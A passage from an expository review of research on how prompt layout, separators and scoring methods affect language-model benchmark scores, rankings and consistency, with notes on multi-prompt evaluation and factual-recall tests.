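Rankings also became more stable. The researchers measured this with rank correlation, which is 1 when two templates put the models in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. For four open models on ARC-Challenge, the average correlation rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On competition mathematics, where the rule-based grader already recognised equivalent expressions, it was 0.96 with both methods. Two models from 2023 also became much more stable with the judge, so the improvement is not only due to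 better training.

This is good evidence that rigid scoring exaggerates the problem, but Hua and colleagues changed more than the scoring. Some of the added stability may come from models reasoning in their written replies, which they can't do when scored by option probabilities. The templates also differed in wording, requested answer form and layout, so the results don't isolate the effect of the small changes that Sclar and colleagues studied.

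Some instability remained even with the judge. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the rank correlation for the four open models was still only 0.50. Human annotators graded replies to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. Correctness depended on the template for 27% of the questions overall and 48% of those from GPQA Diamond. These changes don't show up in average accuracy when gains and losses cancel out.

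#### Accuracy and readability measured separately

Counting the unreadable answers separates the two effects more directly. Mehta (2026), in *Format Sensitivity Index*, did this for 140,000 replies from four models to questions from seven benchmarks. Each question appeared in five wrappers (the text and instructions around it): one plain, one asking for JSON, two asking for labelled fields, and one asking for reasoning before the answer. The index is the difference between a model's best and worst accuracy across the wrappers. A second index is the difference between the highest and lowest share of replies that the grading program could read.

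| Model | Range in accuracy | Range in readable replies |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 76.3 points | 96.9 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | 55.4 points | 74.3 points |
| Mistral 7B | 22.1 points | 28.4 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 2.4 points | 0.3 points |

In the three less stable models, accuracy varied with the share of replies that were readable. Phi-4 scored 0.7% under the JSON wrapper, but only 2.8% of its replies were readable. Of all its replies under this wrapper, 85.3% began with the marks that open a code block, although the prompt forbade them. The score therefore reflects Phi-4's failure to follow the formatting instruction and shows almost nothing about whether it could answer the questions.

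Mehta also fitted a regression to the scores and found that readability strongly predicted accuracy even after allowing for differences between models, tasks and wrappers. Part of this relationship is automatic, because the program marks every unreadable reply wrong. The wrappers are also bigger changes than a new separator, since they ask for different output. Replies were limited to 24 tokens, which probably cut off many that were supposed to reason before answering. The study is therefore better evidence that studies should report readability than of how large layout effects are. Qwen's small variation can't be due to unreadable replies, though some of it may be chance.

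#### Changes in the choice itself

Models also change their choice when every answer is readable. Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, compared questions that have a correct answer with questions about political views and values. They told four models to pick one labelled option and converted every reply to the same set of letters before comparing them. They measured consistency, the share of prompt versions that produce a model's most common answer to a question. If nine of ten versions produce B, consistency is 0.9.

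| Change to the prompt | Questions with a correct answer | Questions about views and values |
|---|---|---|
| Layout (separators, spacing, capitals) | 0.873 | 0.743 |
| Different option labels | 0.827 | 0.771 |
| Reworded instruction | 0.938 | 0.888 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.938 | 0.917 |

Layout changed the answers more often than rewording did. It also affected answers about opinions more than answers about facts, which makes sense if a model has no stable opinions. Answers were far less consistent still when the researchers reordered the options, but those figures are hard to interpret because the description doesn't make clear whether the researchers accounted for the options' new letters when comparing answers.

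These results suggest that the largest spreads come mostly from scoring, but that format still has a smaller effect on the models' choices. Sclar and colleagues' own data are consistent with this. In their tests, 24% of single small format changes shifted accuracy by at least five points when the output had to begin with the expected answer, but only 11% did when they compared the probabilities of valid answers.

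### What changes inside the model

Two studies from 2026 looked at why layout affects the model at all. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how combinations of words in a question affect the model's score for the correct answer. They hide some of the words and record how the score changes. For the two words in "green hand", an idiom for a beginner, the joint effect is

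score with both words − score with "green" only − score with "hand" only + score with neither

The researchers measured how words affect the score in combination, beyond what each word contributes alone. They calculated these effects for all combinations of words, under templates that differed only in details such as capitals and separators. When a change of template altered the model's answer, about half of the important effects switched between supporting and opposing the correct answer. Even when the answer stayed the same, 60% to 80% of the important effects changed sign, more than doubled or fell by more than half.

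Across 50 open models, four factors were associated with greater stability: fine-tuning on instructions, larger size, at least one solved example in the prompt, and an architecture in which every part of the network processes every token. In the separator experiments, however, Llama 3.1 70B varied about as much as the 8B version. The two results may be compatible because the studies measure different things. A larger model could combine the words of a question more consistently and still start its reply in a form that the grader rejects.

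Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, compared the hidden states that a model forms from two prompts with the same meaning. For small differences, they use the approximation

change in log-probability of the answer ≤ gradient × distance between the hidden states

where the gradient is how strongly the log-probability responds to changes in the hidden state. If the distance shrank towards zero in later layers, the two prompts would have to give nearly the same result. In Llama 3.2 3B it grew instead, from almost 0 to about 70. An image classifier that they examined for comparison moved pictures of the same kind of object closer together through most of its layers.

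This fits the idea that models do not learn to treat equivalent prompts as equivalent, but the comparison between the image classifier and the language models is uneven. Liu and Chu first scaled the classifier's states to equal length and seem not to have done so for the language models. Hidden states in language models usually get larger from layer to layer, so the distance between two of them can grow even if they point in similar directions. A high upper limit also allows a large change in the answer but does not show that one happens. Liu and Chu found that forcing the two states to match at a chosen layer reduced sensitivity, though one would expect that almost by construction.

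The study also found that, in nearly all the models, the template explained more of the variation in the next token's score than the question did. This bears on the scoring dispute, because a template that ends in "Answer:" makes any letter more likely as the next token, whatever the question is. The template may therefore affect whether an answer comes next more than it affects which answer. The study covered models of up to 4 billion parameters, some several years old, so the balance may differ in larger ones.

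### Testing with several prompts

If no single format is neutral, a tester can use several and report the range. Moran Mizrahi and colleagues made the case for this in *State of What Art?* (2024), after comparing 20 models on 39 tasks with many rewordings of each instruction. Both the scores and the rankings depended on the wording. They recommend different summaries for different purposes. A developer who will choose one prompt for a product needs the best score, while someone comparing models in general needs the average. They also propose a combined score:

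best × (1 − (best − average))

For the invented models above, this gives 0.72 × 0.94 = 0.677 for A and 0.70 × 0.98 = 0.686 for B, so B scores higher because it is steadier, even though A has the higher peak.

Testing ten formats takes ten times as many runs as testing one, which is expensive when each reply includes a long reasoning trace. FormatSpread reduces the number of runs by testing in small batches and giving more batches to formats that look likely to be the best or worst. With 51,200 runs over 320 formats, it estimated the spread to within one point, while dividing the runs equally gave an estimate that was off by four points. On GPT-3.5, a search of 320 formats cost less than $10 per task on average. Sclar and colleagues accept that one format is enough for someone building a system that will only use that format.

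An average also depends on which formats go into it. Leaving out the "#" separator, which few people would use, raises A's average in the table from 66 to 69.75 and puts it ahead of B. The problem is more serious in tests of latent reasoning, because if one of five formats lets the model write out steps, the average mixes immediate and reasoned answers and measures neither. Testers should check each format for leaked reasoning, then average only over formats that produce the same kind of answer. Reporting the share of unreadable replies for each format, as Mehta recommends, takes no extra work because the grader already has to identify them.

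### Relevance to factual recall

Most of these results concern classification or multiple-choice benchmarks rather than recall. None of the layout experiments asked models to state obscure facts immediately and without answer options. The spreads of 20 or 40 points therefore can't serve as error margins for the recall tests in earlier sections.

The closest result comes from Hua and colleagues, who included SimpleQA in their tests. With the judge, accuracy varied little across the 12 prompts, and the average rank correlation was 0.81. However, the prompts differed only in a sentence of encouragement before the question. None required an immediate answer, and one included the instruction "Use evidence and reasoning", so the stability applies to models that were free to write out their thoughts.

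Human graders found that GPT-4.1-mini was consistently right or consistently wrong across prompts on 44 of the 50 SimpleQA questions they checked (88%). Much of this consistency comes from wrong answers, because a small model gets most SimpleQA questions wrong under any prompt. If it answers about eight of the 50 correctly on average, the six questions that change with the prompt are a large number relative to what it appears to know. Facts that a model recalls only some of the time may be especially sensitive to layout, as opinions were in the comparison by Kamal and colleagues, but nobody has tested this directly.

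Su and colleagues also tested whether a model could find a key in a list of solved examples and return its value. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy ranged from 0% to 95% depending on the separator. A measure of the model's attention to the correct key was 25% higher with a new line than with a space. A model that fails to combine facts listed in a prompt may therefore have had trouble telling where one entry ends and the next begins. Researchers who use such lists to test latent reasoning should check that the model can look up single entries in the same layout.

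Separators may also matter when solved examples are used to keep the model from writing out its steps. If a poor separator obscures the pattern of question and bare answer, the model may go back to explaining itself, and the written reasoning could raise its score. Presenting the examples as earlier chat turns removes the need to choose a separator, since the chat format already marks where each turn ends. When all the examples are in one message, a tester could run the same two-hop questions with several separators and count the replies that contain written steps.
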